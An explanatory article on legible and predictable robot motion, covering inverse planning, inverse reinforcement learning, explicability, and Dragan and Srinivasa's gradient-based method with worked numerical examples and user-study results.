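# Legible robot behavior and robots that communicate their objectives to people

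## How people infer goals from behavior

A robot behaves legibly when it plans its behavior so that a person watching can tell what it is trying to do. Research on legibility is part of human–robot interaction and is closely related to work on robots that choose examples of their own behavior to teach people what they optimize in general. Both depend on a theory of how people infer purpose from movement. Developmental psychologists supplied much of that theory, and cognitive scientists and roboticists expressed it in terms of probability.

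Suppose a robot arm is about to grasp a green object on a table, and a red object sits a little to the left of the green one. The arm can reach straight for the green object, or it can first swing out to the right, away from the red one. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares these two motions by what a person watching would believe at each moment. During the straight reach, the person stays unsure for a good part of the way, because a reach for the red object would start in nearly the same direction. During the swinging reach, the person knows the goal almost at once, although the motion is longer and looks slightly odd.

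The observer is the person who watches an action and draws conclusions from it. The goal is the action's end state, here a hand closed around the green object. The first few centimeters of either motion don't prove which object the hand will reach, since a hand that swings to the right could still take a roundabout route to the red one. The observer considers that very unlikely because people don't expect roundabout routes.

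### The principle of rational action

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, psychologists who study infants, gave a precise account of what people expect of others' actions. Under their principle of rational action, people assume that actions serve to bring about future goal states and that an actor reaches a goal by the most efficient means the situation allows.

Gergely's lecture to roboticists, *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, describes an experiment with twelve-month-olds. The infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over an obstacle to touch a large circle, until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed two new scenes, one in which the small circle made the same jump and one in which it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, a standard sign of surprise, even though they had already seen that movement many times. The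 straight path was new to them but did not revive their interest. For a control group, the obstacle had been behind the small circle from the start, so the jump had never served a purpose. Those infants looked equally long at both scenes, which suggests that the jump surprised the first group because it was no longer needed. Gergely argues that one-year-olds can infer the action, the goal or the constraints of the situation when they can see the other two. For instance, when they see a jump and its destination, they infer an obstacle hidden behind a screen.

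Efficiency in this sense includes limiting danger as well as taking short paths. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed 104 infants aged 12 to 15 months an animated agent that jumped over trenches of different depths. The infants expected the agent to keep the danger low, and they inferred which goal it preferred from how deep a trench it was willing to jump to reach each one, although the jumps were physically identical.

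The actor does not have to be human. *'Obsessed with goals'* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007) lists studies in which infants applied the principle to hands, puppets, robots and geometric shapes. Adults do not always assume that a robot has a goal. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched robots learning a task and described what they thought was happening. Many of them named goals, but one was "not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind". An observer can apply the principle only if they assume the robot has a goal.

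### From action to goal, and from goal to action

Csibra and Gergely distinguish two inferences that people constantly mix. In action-to-goal inference, you see a friend loading ground coffee into a machine and expect a cup of coffee. In goal-to-action inference, you know that your friend wants to make coffee and expect water, heat and a filter. Roboticists have based the legibility of motion on action-to-goal inference and its predictability on goal-to-action inference.

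Inferring a goal from an action and predicting an action from a goal are both inverse problems, in which the evidence is consistent with too many answers. Someone pouring water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. Someone who wants coffee could, in principle, begin by planting a coffee bush. People narrow the possibilities by assuming that others act efficiently, much as the visual system relies on the assumption that light comes from above to judge whether a surface bulges or dips.

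People might infer a goal by assuming that the actor is moving efficiently, by remembering what the action led to last time, or by imagining what they would be trying to achieve in the actor's place. Csibra and Gergely think people use all three methods, but memory does not help with a new action, and imagining oneself in the actor's place works badly when the actor has a different body. Assuming efficiency is therefore the natural way to infer a robot arm's goal. However, an observer who does not know the actor's constraints will misjudge which actions are efficient, and a stranger to the robot does not know about constraints such as its joint limits and blind spots.

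### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the psychological principle into a calculation. Planning runs forward: given a goal and a map, find the cheapest way there. Inverse planning runs the same machinery backward, from the observed way to the probable goal. The backward step is Bayes' rule, applied to each candidate goal $G$:

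$$P(G \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid G)\, P(G)$$

The prior $P(G)$ is how plausible the goal $G$ was before the observer saw any movement. The likelihood $P(\text{actions} \mid G)$ is how probable the observed movements would be if $G$ were the goal. Multiplying the two for every candidate goal and rescaling the results so they add up to 1 gives the observer's belief.

The likelihood needs a cost function $C$, the measure of inefficiency that the observer expects the actor to minimize. A perfectly strict observer would give zero probability to any path except the cheapest, and would then have no explanation at all for a hand that wobbles. So the usual model lets probability fall off exponentially with cost:

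$$P(\xi \mid G) \propto e^{-\beta\, C[\xi]}$$

Here $\xi$ is a complete path to $G$, and each extra unit of cost multiplies the path's probability by $e^{-\beta}$. The larger $\beta$ is, the less the actor tends to stray from the best path.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the exponential from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probability distribution that matches the average characteristics of the observed behavior and adds no further preferences. They apply the rule to whole paths, while Baker and colleagues apply a similar rule to each step, and the two versions can give different probabilities. If two of three equally good routes share their first turn, the whole-path rule gives each route a probability of one third, while the step-by-step rule gives one half to the route that branches off alone and one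 quarter to each of the others.

An observer in the middle of a motion has seen only its beginning, from the start $S$ to the current position $Q$. Dragan and Srinivasa handle this by adding up the probability of all the ways the motion might continue to each goal, relative to all the ways of getting there from the start. If one counts only the cheapest continuation, the result is easy to read:

$$P(\xi_{S\to Q} \mid G) \approx e^{-\beta\,\left(C[\xi_{S\to Q}] \,+\, C^*(Q\to G) \,-\, C^*(S\to G)\right)}$$

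where $C^*$ is the cost of the cheapest path between two points. The bracket is the detour: how much longer the whole trip would be, given what the hand has already done, than a direct trip to $G$.

Some invented numbers illustrate the table example. The objects stand 20 cm apart, the hand starts 50 cm in front of the midpoint between them, cost is path length in centimeters, $\beta$ is 0.5, and both objects are equally plausible beforehand. After the hand has moved 10 cm straight toward the green object, its detour would be just under 1 cm if it were going to the red one, and the observer's belief in green is 62 percent. That belief reaches 86 percent at the halfway point. If the hand instead swings out, so that after 10 cm of travel it is 6 cm to the right and 8 cm forward, the detour is 1.2 cm for green but almost 4 cm for red, and belief in green is already 80 percent. The observer learns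 sooner from this less efficient motion because it would be much less efficient for reaching the red object.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. They showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze toward one of three lettered goals, paused the dot partway, and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in a wall led straight toward goal B. When the dot went around the wall instead, people lowered their rating of B early, as the model does, since a dot heading for B would have used the gap. Across 99 animations, people's ratings correlated at 0.97 with the version of the model in which the actor occasionally changes goals, and at 0.82 with a version in which the goal is fixed.

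The full model's fit is less impressive given that a crude rule, which looks only at the last step and picks whatever the dot just moved toward, reached 0.96. The two agree on most paths. They differ when the last step is ambiguous but the path as a whole is not, and there people's judgments were closer to the full model's. People rated one goal nearly twice as likely as another that the crude rule rated equally likely. When 16 other people judged in hindsight what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment, the fixed-goal version fell to 0.57, while the version with changing goals stayed high at 0.95 and the crude rule reached 0.91.

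These fits are very good, but the experimenters made the problem easy by telling participants that the dots were intelligent aliens heading for goals and by marking the goals with letters. The results therefore concern how people weigh candidate goals they already have, and leave open how people come up with the candidates. The same holds for *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), in which 60 people watched an agent act on an arrangement of blocks and chose which of two final arrangements it was working toward, and in other trials inferred actions. A planning-based model correlated with their judgments at 0.88. Robotics research also assumes a list of candidates. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of robots passing people in hallways, models the pedestrian's inference using a set of candidate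 intents and the cost of the path so far. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) keeps the exponential rule but infers what an agent believes as well as what it wants, so a detour can suggest that the agent is mistaken about the map.

### Reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

So far the observer has known the cost function and lacked only the goal. Often the cost function is the more interesting unknown. A commuter choosing between two routes to work might score each minute as $-1$, each euro of toll as $-2$ and each left turn as $-3$. A free 30-minute route with one left turn scores $-33$, and a 22-minute route with a four-euro toll and no left turns scores $-30$, so the commuter pays the toll. If the weight on money doubles, the toll route scores $-38$ and the commuter takes the free route.

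A rule for scoring behavior in this way is a reward function. The things it counts are features, written $\phi$, and the numbers that say how much each one matters are weights, written $\theta$:

$$R_\theta = \theta^\top \phi = \theta_1\phi_1 + \theta_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

Cost is reward with the sign reversed. An optimal policy is a rule that picks, in every situation, the action that leads to the highest total reward. The commuter's policy covers every junction in town, including those reached only by missing a turn. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward function still applies. For example, a new one-way street can block the commuter's usual route without changing the commuter's preferences.

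Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behavior, assuming that the behavior scores well under that function. A colleague who rides to work with the same driver for a month does this informally. If the driver pays a toll when it saves eight minutes but never when it saves three, the colleague gets a fair idea of how much a minute is worth to the driver.

Ziebart and colleagues built a formal model of drivers' route preferences from more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and fitted one set of weights to the drivers as a group. On trips held back from the fitting, the model's most likely route overlapped with the real one for 79 percent of the distance. The overlap was 72 percent for a model that assumed drivers take the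 fastest route, so speed alone explained most of the drivers' choices, and the learned weights explained some of the rest.

Behavior never fully determines the reward function behind it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) therefore begin by describing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that assigns zero reward to everything, which is useless because it makes any behavior optimal. The ambiguity matters little to someone who only wants to copy an expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. The ambiguity matters more to someone who wants to know what a machine will do in a new situation,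 because two reward functions can fit all the behavior seen so far and still imply different behavior there.

### Goals, objectives and who does the inferring

The taxi study also shows how a goal differs from an objective. The records contained about 13,000 trips with many different destinations, and Ziebart and colleagues assumed that a single set of weights governed them all. Each trip's goal is its destination, while the weights are the objective, which the driver or robot optimizes across all situations. After learning the weights, the researchers could guess a driver's destination from the first part of a route. A taxi heading west is on a poor route to anywhere in the east, so eastern destinations become unlikely, and the choice among the western ones depends on the prior.

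Goal inference holds the cost function fixed and solves for $G$, while objective inference solves for the cost function itself, represented by $\theta$. Research on legible motion is mostly about goals, and research on teaching people through chosen examples is about objectives. Knowing one is not enough to determine the other. For example, an observer may be certain that the arm is reaching for the green object but not know how close it would pass to someone's hand on the way.

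Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) make the same point with a self-driving car in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. On an empty highway, a cautious car and an aggressive one both keep to their lane at the speed limit, so a passenger could ride for hours without learning which one it was. The passenger can tell when the car has to merge next to another vehicle, because a cautious car brakes and merges behind it, while an aggressive one speeds up and cuts in front.

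In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine usually infers a person's goals from the person's actions. Huang and colleagues reverse these roles, so the robot needs an observer model, a mathematical model of how a person draws conclusions from what the robot does. The formulas are almost the same, but the noise in them represents something different. With taxi drivers, the exponential allowed for people who drive imperfectly. Here the robot acts optimally under its own reward function, and the exponential allows for a person who cannot quite tell the best path from one that is nearly as good.

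The swap also changes what the actor can do about the inference. The taxi drivers were taking passengers to their destinations, and in the model they don't choose streets for what the choice would reveal about them. A robot with an observer model can calculate, before it moves, what each possible motion would lead the observer to believe.

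## Legible and predictable behavior are different things

A robot with an observer model can move legibly, so that an observer works out its goal, or predictably, the way an observer who already knows the goal expects. Many roboticists treated these as a single aim, assuming that a robot that moves as people expect will also make its intentions clear. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that the two are separate properties of motion and often conflict.

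Dragan and Srinivasa use handwriting to explain the difference between legible and predictable behavior. People write carefully in a note for someone else but fall back on habit in a diary. A friend who opened the diary would expect the habitual scrawl, so careful letters would be easier to read but surprising.

### Two probabilities

In the 2014 journal version of the work, Dragan and Srinivasa define legible motion as "motion that enables an observer to quickly and confidently infer the correct goal". Predictable motion is "motion that matches what an observer would expect, given the goal". With $\xi$ for the motion and $G^*$ for the robot's true goal, the two aims are:

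$$\text{predictable: } \max_\xi P(\xi \mid G^*) \qquad\qquad \text{legible: } \max_\xi P(G^* \mid \xi)$$

Almost any motion reveals its goal on arrival, so legibility depends on how soon an observer can infer the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore score a motion by the observer's belief in the goal $G^*$ along the way, giving more weight to the early part. Roboticists still use their definitions of legibility and predictability, for example in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025).

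Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities. If all the candidate goals are equally plausible beforehand, then

$$P(G^* \mid \xi) = \frac{P(\xi \mid G^*)}{\sum_G P(\xi \mid G)}$$

Legible motion maximizes the whole fraction, whereas predictable motion maximizes only the numerator, so a robot can also make its motion more legible by making it a poor fit for the other goals.

For the arm reaching for the green object, the more predictable motion is the less legible one. If the likelihood of the first 10 cm of the straight reach is scaled to 1 for a green goal, it is 0.62 for a red goal. On the same scale, the reach that swings to the right has a likelihood of 0.55 for green and 0.14 for red. The straight reach is more predictable because it is more likely given the true goal, green. The swinging reach is more legible because it is about four times as likely for green as for red, while the straight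 reach is only 1.6 times as likely.

Legibility and predictability do not conflict when the efficient motion toward the true goal would make no sense for any other goal. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* gives the example of a corridor with a possible destination at each end. The efficient path to one end leads away from the other, so the most predictable motion is also the most legible.

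Legibility and predictability can also coincide because the robot has no clearer option. Dragan and Srinivasa computed the most legible motion toward the middle of several goals and found that it was the predictable one, because a swing to either side would have suggested a neighboring goal. The observer may remain unsure for much of that motion, but any exaggeration would make the goal even less clear.

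### A test with three characters

Dragan and Srinivasa then tested whether the conflict occurs with real observers. They hypothesized only that some task has two possible motions, one that people find more predictable and another that they find more legible. They recruited 432 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a simulated point, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a human whose head the researchers had cropped out to hide the direction of gaze. Each character had a direct motion and an exaggerated one. HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements were the same in both.

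Some participants judged predictability. After seeing the starting position, they drew the path they expected the character to take to the goal. They then watched both videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each motion matched their expectation. On average, they rated the direct motion 0.8 points higher.

Other participants judged legibility by each watching a single video and stopping it as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came. The mean score was 6.75 for the exaggerated motion and 5.73 for the direct one, while guessing at random times would have scored 2.5.

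Both differences were statistically significant but small, with the choice of motion explaining about 2 percent of the variation in people's responses in each case. The legibility score is also somewhat crude, because it treats people who guess wrong as if they would never change their minds. When Dragan and Srinivasa instead estimated the probability of a correct answer at each moment, it was higher throughout for the exaggerated motion. The advantage was clear for the point and for HERB but weaker for the human. People who watched the human arm were usually right but took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity lowers their confidence.

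The prediction that direct motion would be more predictable failed for HERB, whose exaggerated motion people found at least as expected. Participants had mostly drawn straight lines for the point and the human, but their drawings for HERB were split between straight lines and paths that resembled the exaggerated motion.

To find out why, the researchers asked five new people without a technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the object. All five described a different motion or gave a different reason for it:

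- One expected HERB to come in from the right because its hand was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object.
- One also expected an approach from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a person.
- One thought HERB would move one joint at a time, so that its hand would travel in two straight segments meeting at a point on the right.
- One expected it to grasp the bottle from above, since that would suit its hand better.
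- One expected it to push against the other object and use it as a prop.

In the observer model, everyone expects a smooth, direct reach. None of the five did, and no single cost function would have made HERB predictable to all of them. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the individual observer.

HERB's exaggerated motion was still more legible, which Bayes' rule may explain. Someone who expects HERB to approach the right-hand object from the right will take a swing to the right as a sign that it is reaching for that object, whatever the reason for the expectation. Legibility depends on how much better a motion fits the true goal than the alternatives, so an error in the cost function matters little if it affects all the goals alike. The same error can still reduce predictability, which depends directly on what the observer expects for one goal.

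### Explicability, transparency and a second meaning of "predictable"

In task planning, which is coarser than motion planning, a robot plans a sequence of actions, such as picking up a tray, carrying it to a table and putting it down. In *Explicability?*, a survey of the field's terminology, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) point out that people's expectations are harder to guess in task planning, because it has no default as simple as the one in motion planning, where a robot can usually assume that people expect short paths. The survey makes an exception for arms with many joints, which fits what happened with HERB.

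Researchers in task planning therefore distinguish the robot's planning model from the human's model of the robot. A plan is explicable if it is close to one the human would expect from their model of the robot. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced the term in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015). They assumed that people understand a plan by labeling each action with the larger task it belongs to, and they trained a program to imitate that labeling. Chakraborti and colleagues object that someone may be able to say what every action is for without having expected the plan.

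Explicability is close to what Dragan and colleagues call predictability. Task planners, however, use "predictability" to mean whether an observer who has seen the beginning of a plan can tell how the rest will go. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) calls this t-predictability. The robot chooses its first $t$ actions so that the observer can anticipate the remaining ones. Someone cooking with a robot may know which dish it is making but still need to know what order it will cut the vegetables in.

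A plan can be explicable without being t-predictable, or t-predictable without being explicable. If two equally short routes lead to the goal, both are explicable, but the observer cannot tell which one the robot will take. In another of the survey's examples, a robot takes a detour because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. An observer who does not know this finds the detour inexplicable, but can easily anticipate the rest of it once the robot has started.

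Chakraborti and colleagues treat "transparent" planning as another name for legible planning, as do Persiani and Hellström (2026) in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. Persiani and Hellström also use "transparency" more broadly, for making a planner's decisions understandable.

| Term | What the observer starts with | What the robot aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility, transparency | Several possible goals | The observer identifies the true goal early |
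| Predictability of motion | The goal | The motion matches the observer's expectation |
| Explicability | The goal and a possibly mistaken model of the robot | The plan is close to one the observer expects |
| t-predictability | The goal and the first $t$ actions | The observer can anticipate the remaining actions |
| Goal obfuscation, privacy | Several possible goals | The observer cannot single out the true goal |

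### Counting the goals that remain

Legibility in task planning does not have to involve probabilities. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, count goals instead. Their observer knows which actions the robot can take but sees them only through limited sensors. When the plan is over, the observer has a set $b_n$ of states that the world could now be in, given the sensor readings. A plan is j-legible if it achieves the true goal and at most $j$ of the candidate goals $\mathcal{G}$ hold in any of those states:

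$$\left|\{G \in \mathcal{G} : G \text{ holds in some } s \in b_n\}\right| \le j$$

If $j$ is 1, the observer knows the goal.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that manages a port. Its human supervisor knows the initial stock, but the sensors show only that some crate has gone aboard a ship or that some new cargo has arrived. If the robot loads a red crate before taking in new cargo, the supervisor can work out from the remaining stock which crate left, but not if the new cargo arrives first. Both orders are equally efficient and leave the port in the same state, so the robot can be legible here without losing efficiency.

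An observer of this kind ignores efficiency. It considers a goal possible as long as some plan for reaching it fits the observations, however roundabout that plan is. It would learn nothing about the goal from the arm's swing to the right, because the hand could still turn back to the red object.

Persiani and Hellström keep the discrete actions but account for efficiency again. For each candidate goal, they divide the cost of the best plan by the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the actions seen so far. Suppose fetching the mail takes at least 10 steps, but at least 16 if the plan must include the robot's actions so far. The ratio for mail is then 0.625, while a goal the robot is approaching efficiently has a ratio of 1. An exponential rule turns these ratios into probabilities, and a plan is more legible the closer the true goal's probability is to 1. On standard planning problems,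 more legible plans were generally less efficient, and the robot's legibility could be improved much less on some problems than on others.

The opposite of a j-legible plan, which leaves at most $j$ goals possible, is a k-ambiguous plan, which leaves at least $k$ possible. A plan that leaves exactly two of five goals possible is therefore both 2-legible and 2-ambiguous. Kulkarni and colleagues propose k-ambiguous plans for robots with an adversary watching. Chakraborti and colleagues found that researchers use "privacy" and "obfuscation" interchangeably for this kind of behavior.

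The survey uses "security" for a stricter standard, under which the robot produces the same observations whichever of the remaining goals is real. An adversary who reruns the planning program with each goal then learns nothing. Obfuscation only has to leave the observer unsure, but a robot can also act to make a decoy goal look more likely than the real one.

### Surprising but clear

These terms are hard to apply to a motion that is surprising but clear. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) describes an office robot that may be fetching either coffee or mail. It moves across a grid but can never go back up or revisit a square. Suppose it moves so far to the right that it can no longer reach the mail, along a path that is also a very poor route to the coffee. The path is clearly inexplicable, but it is perfectly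 legible under the definition of Dragan and colleagues. Its probability is zero if the goal is mail, so coffee is the only possible goal left, however poor the route.

Sreedharan and colleagues argue that a real observer may conclude that the robot is doing something else or has malfunctioned. They add this hypothesis to the observer model, with a small prior probability, and treat all paths as equally likely under it. Suppose the priors are 0.495 each for coffee and mail and 0.01 for "something else", and every path has a likelihood of 0.02 under "something else". If a path rules out mail and has a likelihood of 0.3 under coffee, the observer is more than 99 percent sure of coffee. If the path's likelihood under coffee is only 0.0001, the observer is 80 percent sure that the robot is doing something else.

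In an online experiment, researchers showed each participant the beginning of either a roundabout path or the expected one and asked what the robot was after. Of the 30 people who saw the roundabout path, 27 said the robot wanted neither the coffee nor the mail. Of the 31 who saw the expected path, 28 correctly named the coffee. But the researchers had made "neither" an easy answer by telling participants that the robot might have other tasks and by placing an unrelated object, a plant or a trash bin, in the direction of each path. Some people may have thought the robot was heading for that object. Dragan and Srinivasa saw a similar reaction even with only two goals in the scene. When a simulated point exaggerated its motion far enough, people increasingly believed it was heading for neither.

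Behavior can also be unsurprising but unclear. Sreedharan and colleagues showed some people a robot's path that could lead to either the coffee or the mail, and others a path that could lead only to the coffee. On a seven-point scale, average surprise was about 2.2 for the ambiguous path and 1.9 for the clear one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each group had just over 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but people clearly did not need to know the robot's destination to find its path ordinary.

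If an observer doubts that their list of goals is complete, then, a plan has to be reasonably explicable to be legible, though it can be explicable without being legible. The arm's swing to the right is explicable enough, because it is a little more than half as likely as the straight reach and is still a sensible way to get to the green object. Sreedharan and colleagues add that people may accept stranger behavior if they know that the robot is trying to communicate, since that would explain the detour. Those people would be much harder to model, because they would be reasoning about what the robot expects them to infer.

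## How a robot plans legible motion

A robot with an observer model can score any motion for legibility, but it still has to find one that scores well among infinitely many possible motions. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) start from the most efficient path and adjust it in small steps, each of which helps the modeled observer recognize the goal sooner. Many later researchers have built on their formulas or used them as a benchmark.

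### From a partial path to a belief

Suppose the hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$. Dragan and Srinivasa measure how well this movement fits a goal $G$ by the share of all possible trips from $S$ to $G$ that would begin with it, weighting each trip by its probability. If a trip's cost $C$ is the sum of the costs of its parts, the share is

$$P(\xi_{S\to Q} \mid G) = \frac{e^{-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]} \int e^{-C[\xi_{Q\to G}]}\, d\xi}{\int e^{-C[\xi_{S\to G}]}\, d\xi}$$

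The numerator integrates over all trajectories that continue from $Q$ to $G$, and the denominator over all trajectories from $S$ to $G$. The factor $\beta$ sets how fast probability falls as cost rises, and it is 1 throughout this section.

No robot can add up infinitely many paths one by one, so Dragan and Srinivasa use Laplace's method, which estimates the integral from the cheapest path alone. Any small departure from that path raises the cost roughly in proportion to the square of its size. The probabilities therefore form a bell curve around the cheapest path, and the integral is the curve's height times its width:

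$$\int e^{-C[\xi_{X\to Y}]}\, d\xi \;\approx\; e^{-C^*(X\to Y)} \cdot \frac{(2\pi)^{k/2}}{\sqrt{|H|}}$$

Here $C^*$ is the cost of the cheapest path, $k$ is the number of coordinates that describe a path, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that records how steeply the cost rises around the cheapest path.

The width matters only if it differs between goals. Dragan and Srinivasa use a cost that adds up the squared speed over the motion, $C[\xi] = \frac{1}{2}\int |\xi'(t)|^2 dt$. This cost is quadratic, so $H$ is the same for every goal and the width cancels when the robot compares them. With other costs, leaving out the width is a simplification, because one goal may have many nearly optimal routes and another only one.

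Bayes' rule turns these shares into beliefs. The cost of the path so far is also the same for every goal, so it cancels too:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \;\propto\; e^{\,C^*(S\to G)\, -\, C^*(Q\to G)}\, P(G)$$

The exponent is the hand's progress toward $G$, measured by how much the effort needed for the rest of the trip has fallen. The modeled observer considers only where the hand is now, so it forms the same belief whether the hand loops around on its way to $Q$ or goes there directly, though a real person would probably notice the loop.

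### An example with two goals

Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for goal B at (1, 4), while the other candidate, goal A, is at (−1, 4). The cost is path length, and both goals are equally plausible beforehand. They are also equally far from the start, so the observer's belief depends only on the hand's current distances to them, $d_A$ and $d_B$:

$$P(B \mid Q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d_A - d_B)}}$$

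Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5, 2), the hand is 2.50 from A and 2.06 from B, which gives a belief in B of 0.61. At (1.5, 2), it is still 2.06 from B but 3.20 from A, and the belief rises to 0.76, entirely because the hand is farther from A. A path that runs straight to (1.5, 2) and then straight to B is about 11 percent longer than the direct one.

The legibility score is a weighted average of such beliefs over the whole motion. If $p(t)$ is the belief in the true goal at time $t$ and $T$ is the duration of the motion, the score is

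$$\text{Legibility} = \frac{2}{T^2} \int_0^T (T - t)\; p(t)\, dt$$

The weight $T - t$ falls steadily to zero by the end of the motion, and the factor $2/T^2$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. The scores in the table are approximations based on three moments and on the assumption that the hand passes (1.5, 2) halfway through the motion's duration.

| Share of the time elapsed | Weight | Belief in B, straight path | Belief in B, bent path |
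|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| One half | 2 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Weighted average | | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Persiani and Hellström use a similar average for plans made of separate actions. They score the plan after one action, after two, and so on, with weights that can favor the early scores.

### Why exaggeration emerges

To improve a path, the robot treats it as a list of points and works out which way to move each one to raise the score. This is gradient ascent, and it begins with the most efficient path. If $G^*$ is the true goal and $p_G$ is the observer's belief in goal $G$ when the hand is at point $Q$, the best direction in which to move that point is

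$$(T - t)\; p_{G^*} \sum_{G} p_G \left( \nabla C^*(Q\to G) - \nabla C^*(Q\to G^*) \right)$$

The bracket points in the direction that raises the cost of reaching the other goals relative to the true one. The more likely another goal seems to the observer, the more it contributes to that direction. With two goals, the push is proportional to the product of the observer's beliefs in each goal, so it is strongest when the observer is undecided and fades as the observer becomes sure.

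In the example, moving the halfway point 0.1 to the right raises the belief in B from 0.608 to 0.628. Moving it 0.1 forward, toward the goals, raises the belief only to 0.612. The best direction is therefore almost directly to the right, away from A. The robot moves every point a little in its best direction, smooths the changes along the path to prevent kinks, and repeats the calculation. Over many repetitions, the straight line bulges to the right.

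Exaggeration is one of the twelve principles of animation developed at Disney, and some earlier roboticists had programmed such principles into robots directly. In Dragan and Srinivasa's planner, exaggeration instead results from comparing the true goal with the other possible goals, without any rule about bending or swinging out.

Further exaggeration helps less in this example. A path through (2.5, 2) is 38 percent longer than the direct one but raises the halfway belief only to 0.82. The belief cannot exceed 0.88, because the goals are 2 apart and the hand's distances to them cannot differ by more than that. This ceiling disappears when the cost is squared speed, so Dragan and Srinivasa have to limit the exaggeration with a separate constraint, the trust region.

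### What shapes the motion

Goals that are close together need more exaggeration. If A and B were 1 apart instead of 2, the belief in B halfway along the straight path would be only 0.53. Shrinking the whole scene has a similar effect. At half the size, the belief would be 0.55, because the detour back to A would be shorter. The weighting function determines whether the exaggeration comes earlier or later in the motion.

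A third goal can make the same exaggeration misleading. Suppose there is also a goal C at (3, 4), so that B is in the middle. The point (1.5, 2) is halfway along the straight path to C. At that point the belief in C is 0.54 and the belief in B is 0.35, compared with a belief in B of 0.41 halfway along the straight path to B. This is why Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible motion toward a middle goal was the direct one.

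Obstacles complicate the cost function because people expect a robot to keep its distance from them. Dragan and Srinivasa tried a cost function that combined smooth motion with obstacle avoidance. To distinguish the goals, the planner moved the path much closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect. This made the motion more legible but reduced clearance, which could matter if the obstacle is fragile or the robot's position is uncertain.

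Obstacles also make the calculation harder. The robot needs to know the lowest cost of reaching each goal from each point on the path. When the cost is based on squared speed, a simple formula gives these values, and the planner runs in real time even for an arm with many joints. With obstacles and many joints, the robot has to approximate them. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that the approximation need not be accurate in general, as long as its errors have little effect on the comparison between goals.

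Gradient ascent can also stop at a local optimum, a path that no small change improves even though a very different path would score higher. Dragan and Srinivasa found that different starting paths could lead to different results, and that starting from the most efficient path did not guarantee the best one. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) keeps their score and observer model but replaces gradient ascent with STOMP, an optimizer that tries random variations of a path and needs no gradient.

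The observer's position also matters, because someone sitting beside the robot may hardly see a swing to the right. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, therefore project the path and the goals onto the observer's 2D view and calculate the costs there. In one of their scenes, the farther of two bottles appears higher in the side view, so a robot reaching for it exaggerates its motion upward. The cost of this motion to the robot is no higher than that of a swing to the right. The motion is clearer from the side but less clear to an observer who could see the hand's exact position in space.

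Nikolaidis and colleagues also model an observer who loses sight of the robot's hand when it passes behind an object. The shape of the hidden part of the path cannot affect what the observer believes, so the robot moves almost straight there and exaggerates its motion where the observer can see it. In large user studies, people found the motions planned for their viewpoint, and those planned around hidden areas, significantly more legible than motions planned for an observer who sees everything.

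### How well the formulas match people

By 2022, roboticists had proposed many formulas for scoring legibility. They usually tested a new formula by generating the motion it scored highest, showing people that motion and one from a rival method, and asking them to guess the robot's goal. Comparing ten formulas this way would take 45 experiments, one for each pair. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, instead collected people's guesses about a fixed set of motions and checked how well each of ten formulas predicted those guesses.

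Researchers filmed a robot arm making eight motions designed by hand, each toward one of three objects. One of the motions was meant to confuse. From each film they made four clips, which stopped after 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the motion. Each of 640 people watched the four clips of one motion in order and, after each clip, guessed which object the arm was moving toward. The researchers measured legibility as the share of correct guesses.

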